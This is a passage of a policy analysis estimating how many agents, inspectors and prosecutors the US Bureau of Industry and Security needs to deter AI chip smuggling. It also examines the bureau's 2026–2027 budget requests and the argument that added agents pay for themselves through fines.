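More agents would also shorten investigations, which lowers the detection probability needed to deter smuggling. For a smuggler who can earn a 10% annual return, a 20% break-even probability rises to 27% if punishment comes three years after the gain, but to 22% if it comes after one year.

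### How many agents

At 23 cases each, 150 special agents have about 3,450 cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* uses a benchmark of 6 to 10 cases per agent, which is what comparable FBI and HSI agents handle. Meeting that benchmark would take 345 agents at 10 cases each, or 575 at 6.

The bureau asked for 193 more agents in 2026, which would have brought the total to 343. That is enough for the top of its benchmark range but far from the bottom.

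This calculation leaves out the leads that agents haven't yet turned into cases, about 19 per agent or 2,850 in all. If BIS opened a case for each of them, it would have 6,300 cases and need 630 agents at ten cases each, or 1,050 at six. Many leads are presumably worthless, so these are upper limits.

None of this is enough to determine how many agents the chip controls need, because the cases cover every kind of dual-use export. Suppose 40 smuggling operations are active in a year, and 60% of them, or 24, are flagged along with 98 honest companies. If each of the 122 flags takes 40 hours to resolve, that would occupy about three agents working 1,800 hours a year each. Fully investigating the 24 real cases would take another five agents at 400 hours per case, or 53 at 4,000 hours per case. The 4,000-hour figure is more plausible for a network that spans several countries.

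On these assumptions, 8 to 56 agents could investigate every flagged chip operation. With 200 operations, the top of Epoch AI's range for sellers, the full investigations alone would take 27 to 267 agents. BIS could therefore come close to credible chip enforcement with its current agents if there are few smuggling operations, but it might have to drop a third of its other work.

BIS agents also work with other agencies. Operation Gatekeeper involved BIS's Dallas office, HSI in Dallas and the FBI's offices in New York and Washington, according to the Department of Justice. Help from other agencies reduces the number of agents BIS needs but adds to those agencies' costs.

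### How many visits

Suppose 500 foreign sites hold enough controlled chips to be worth regular checks. Visiting each one quarterly would take 2,000 visits a year, more than the 1,440 or so that BIS makes for all goods. Chips that disappeared just after a visit could go unnoticed for three months, and the average delay before discovery would be about six weeks.

At each visit, inspectors would pick 59 chips at random. If 5% of the chips were missing, the chance of picking at least one missing chip would be 1 − 0.95^59, or 95%. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need to pick 299 chips to have the same chance. Smaller samples also work if the missing chips stay missing. With 5% missing, a sample of 20 chips gives a 64% chance per visit, but a 98% chance over four visits.

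Checking a sample of 59 chips takes about an hour at a minute per chip, so inspectors would spend most of their time travelling, checking documents and writing the report. If each visit takes two people three working days, 2,000 visits would need about 55 people working 220 days a year. BIS would need at least another dozen for its checks on other goods. The total is close to the 65 officials BIS wants abroad, but partly by coincidence, because nobody has published a count of sites.

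The table shows which assumptions matter most.

| Assumption | Change | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per agent | From 10 to 6 | 345 to 575 agents |
| Leads that become cases | From none to all | 345 to 630 agents |
| Hours per chip case | From 400 to 4,000 | 8 to 56 agents |
| Visits to each site | From 1 to 4 a year | 14 to 55 inspectors |
| Number of sites | From 500 to 2,000 | 55 to 218 inspectors |
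| Sample per visit | From 20 to 59 chips | Almost no change |

BIS could narrow most of these ranges using its own files. It presumably knows how many of its cases concern chips, and it could record how many hours each takes. The number of sites is harder to estimate, because a smuggler's site won't be on any list.

### What BIS asked for and what it got

The Trump administration asked Congress for large increases in both 2026 and 2027. The table combines figures from the bureau's 2026 request, Kessler's testimony and James (2026), *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Dollar amounts are in millions.

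| | 2024 | 2026 request | 2026 outcome | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | 191 | 303 | 235 | 450 |
| Enforcement | 86 | 192 | 122 | 301 |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 473 | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 12 (in 2025) | 30 | 25 | 65 |

For 2026, the House committee proposed the full $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), and the Senate committee proposed $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The final act, signed on 23 January 2026, gave the bureau $235 million. Enforcement received about a third of the extra money requested for it but less than a quarter of the extra positions.

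The 2027 request would add 370 enforcement positions. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) lists 290 agents and 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* reports 23 support specialists. These figures add up to 370, so the total presumably includes the 40 extra officers abroad.

BIS probably had between 150 and 200 agents in 2026. The 290 requested agents would bring the total to between 440 and 490, enough to cut the present caseload to seven or eight cases per agent. If each agent handled ten cases instead, the bureau could take on a third to a half of the waiting leads. The request is roughly the right size by the bureau's own benchmark. Whether it is the right size for chip enforcement depends on how many of the new agents work on chips.

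Congress hasn't passed a final bill. The House bill, which the House Appropriations Committee approved in May, provides the full $450 million, according to the committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that the House had cleared a stopgap measure to fund the government until 11 December.

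In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) expects another stopgap, which would keep agencies at existing funding levels. Senator Mike Rounds told reporters it might last "until sometime in February or March". The White House has reportedly suggested 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year. Unless Congress makes an exception for BIS, the bureau can't begin the expansion until the stopgap ends.

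### Why the budget figures differ

Published figures for these requests differ mostly because they measure different things. The 91.5% increase for 2027 given in several reports is for the whole bureau, while Kessler's 147% is for enforcement alone. Roll Call's figure of nearly $152 million covers the 290 agents and 23 support staff. Most of the remaining $27 million of the $179 million increase is for the other 57 posts.

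The 2026 request was an increase of $112 million over the $191 million that Congress had provided, or $132 million if the baseline excludes the $20 million of emergency money that the White House budget office withheld.

The same budget document gives two figures for enforcement in 2024, $86 million and $54.7 million. The smaller one includes only spending the government classifies as defence-related.

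According to James's figures, the bureau's budget grew from $112.5 million in 2017 to $191 million in 2023, then stayed flat until 2026. Inflation absorbed some of that growth, but not most of it. Export Compliance Manager (2025), a trade magazine, contradicts these figures by stating that the budget hadn't risen in nearly a decade.

### Do agents pay for themselves?

Defending the 2027 request, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told a House subcommittee that agents fine companies and so make "way, way more revenue for the United States of America". A year earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security made a similar case, reporting that each agent had generated an average of over $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012.

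A few cases account for much of that average. If BIS had 100 to 150 agents throughout the twelve years to 2024, the average implies a total of $4 billion to $6 billion, of which Seagate and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE account for about $1.5 billion. In the latest year that the 2026 request covers, the bureau's civil and criminal fines came to about $11.5 million, or $77,000 per agent.

Recent penalties are just as uneven. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology in the twelve months to May 2026. Applied Materials and Cadence accounted for $347 million of that.

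Adding 290 agents and their support staff would cost nearly $152 million a year, or about $524,000 per new agent. The table compares that cost with penalties per agent, assuming 150 agents in the recent periods.

| Period | Penalties per agent per year |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $77,000 |
| Twelve months to May 2026, without the two largest cases | About $490,000 |
| Twelve months to May 2026, all cases | About $2.8 million |
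| Average since 2012 | $3.3 million |

New agents would easily cover their cost if they produced large cases at the same rate as existing agents. But BIS presumably gives its biggest cases priority already, so an additional agent is more likely to work on smaller ones. If the two largest cases are excluded, new agents would roughly break even. In a year like fiscal 2024, they would recover about 15% of their cost. Lutnick's claim is plausible over a long period that includes another case the size of ZTE, but wrong in many individual years.

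The total collected in fines is a poor measure of deterrence. Suppose each punished smuggler pays $10 million. With 40 active smugglers and a 5% yearly risk of punishment, the government collects $20 million a year on average. If the risk rises to 20% and only ten smugglers remain, it still collects $20 million, although smuggling has fallen by three-quarters. If the risk rises further and the last ten give up, it collects nothing.

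An agency that needs fines to justify its budget also has a reason to pursue the wrong targets. It could collect $100 million from a multinational that misread a rule, but perhaps nothing from a front company that shipped 2,000 chips to China, even though punishing the front company's owner could do more to deter smugglers.

A better measure for Congress would be the number of chips that enforcement keeps out of China. If the $179 million increase stopped a tenth of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025, it would cost about $6,400 per chip, a quarter of a chip's price. If it stopped a hundredth, it would cost $64,000 per chip. Nobody can yet say which is closer.

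### How long the hiring would take

Even with the money, BIS couldn't add 290 agents quickly, because new agents need background checks, security clearances and months of training before they can run a case. In its 2026 request, BIS budgeted for only 176 full-time years of work from 226 new enforcement positions because people would join during the year, and even that assumed fast hiring.

Suppose BIS starts with 200 agents, hires 100 a year and loses 8% of its agents each year. It would have 284 after one year, 361 after two and about 500 after four. At the end of the first year, more than a third of them would be newcomers, and experienced agents would have to spend time training them instead of working on cases.

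Investigations add a further delay. Public charges in the Super Micro case came about two years or more after the alleged scheme began, so agents hired in late 2027 might produce their first major convictions around 2030. Smugglers could respond sooner if they noticed more visits and more questions from suppliers, but those deterred only by convictions could continue for years.

### Who would prosecute the cases

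More investigators help only if prosecutors can take their cases. Funding for the Justice Department's National Security Division, which handles many export cases, fell from $128 million in 2025 to $117.2 million in 2026, according to James. The administration wants to raise it by 5% in 2027, to $123 million, while raising BIS enforcement funding by 147%.

In the earlier calculation, doubling the share of flags that agents investigated raised the sanction probability from 14% to 29%. If prosecutors could handle no more cases than before, the chance that a proven case ended in a penalty would fall from 80% to 40%. The sanction probability would then be 0.6 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14%, the same as before agents investigated more flags.

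The real effect should be smaller because federal prosecutors' offices around the country also bring export cases. The House bill would increase their funding by $128 million to $2.7 billion, though they have many other crimes to deal with. BIS can also impose civil fines without the Justice Department, and some of its 57 proposed posts are for that work. But civil fines do little to smugglers without assets, so a shortage of prosecutors would weaken deterrence most for this group, for whom the threat of prison matters most.

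Technical experts could be another bottleneck. BIS had 33 in 2025 and wants 38 more. Assuming it added no others in 2026, hiring them would bring the total to 71 for 440 to 490 agents, or one expert for every six or seven agents, compared with one for every 4.5 in 2025.

### When more staff stop helping

Agents normally start with the most promising flags, so the ones they now ignore are probably weaker. Suppose they can prove 60% of the cases in the better half but only 30% in the weaker half. Investigating every flag would then raise the sanction probability from 14% to 22%, not 29%. That is still slightly above the 20% target.

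After that, more agents would add little unless they found new flags or worked faster. Spending on the sales registry, informants or visits might then help more than spending on investigators. The IRS doesn't seem to have reached this point with audits, but it has far better information about taxpayers than BIS has about chip buyers.

For another rough comparison, Chalfin and McCrary estimated that 10% more police leads to about 5% less crime. If smuggling responded the same way, going from 299 to 669 positions would reduce it by about a third. That is probably too high, because the estimate comes from much smaller changes in police numbers and export investigators are less visible than uniformed officers.

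Returns to added staff can also increase for a while. Suppose 100 operations are active and BIS can get ten of them punished each year, a 10% risk. If more staff raise the number to 20, the risk reaches 20% and some operations give up. Once only 50 remain, the same staff can punish 40% of them, which may persuade others to stop. An expansion that leaves the risk just below the break-even probability could therefore deter much less smuggling than a slightly larger one. This is an argument for concentrating new agents on chips, or on a few countries, instead of spreading them evenly over every kind of export.

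### Would the cases go ahead?

The most serious objection to hiring is that BIS may be held back more by a lack of permission to investigate than by a lack of staff. CBS News's sources allege that Lutnick and others impeded inquiries into Nvidia chips in 2025. A spokesperson for Lutnick called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026).

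Lawmakers had raised similar concerns before these reports. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand information about what she called a failure to enforce the chip controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn*, 2026).

Willingness to pursue cases is effectively a fifth factor in the calculation. If superiors blocked half of the chip cases that agents wanted to pursue, the sanction probability from investigating every flag would fall from 29% back to 14%. BIS would then be paying for more than twice as many agents without raising the sanction probability.

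The administration's budget requests are some evidence that it wants to enforce the controls. A department that wanted to protect smugglers would have little reason to ask for 290 more agents, and BIS promises that their work will make "deterrence unmistakable". But the request doesn't show which cases the new agents would be free to bring. The department could want large fines from foreign companies and still be reluctant to pursue cases that embarrass Nvidia or complicate talks with China.

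Slow decisions could limit what the new staff can do, even if nobody intends to protect anyone. In the Bloomberg article that Transport Topics reprinted, people familiar with the department said Lutnick often demands the final word and has delayed everything from chip licences to staff travel. A programme of 2,000 foreign visits a year would mean about 40 trips a week, and short-notice checks would be impossible if each trip had to wait for the secretary's approval.
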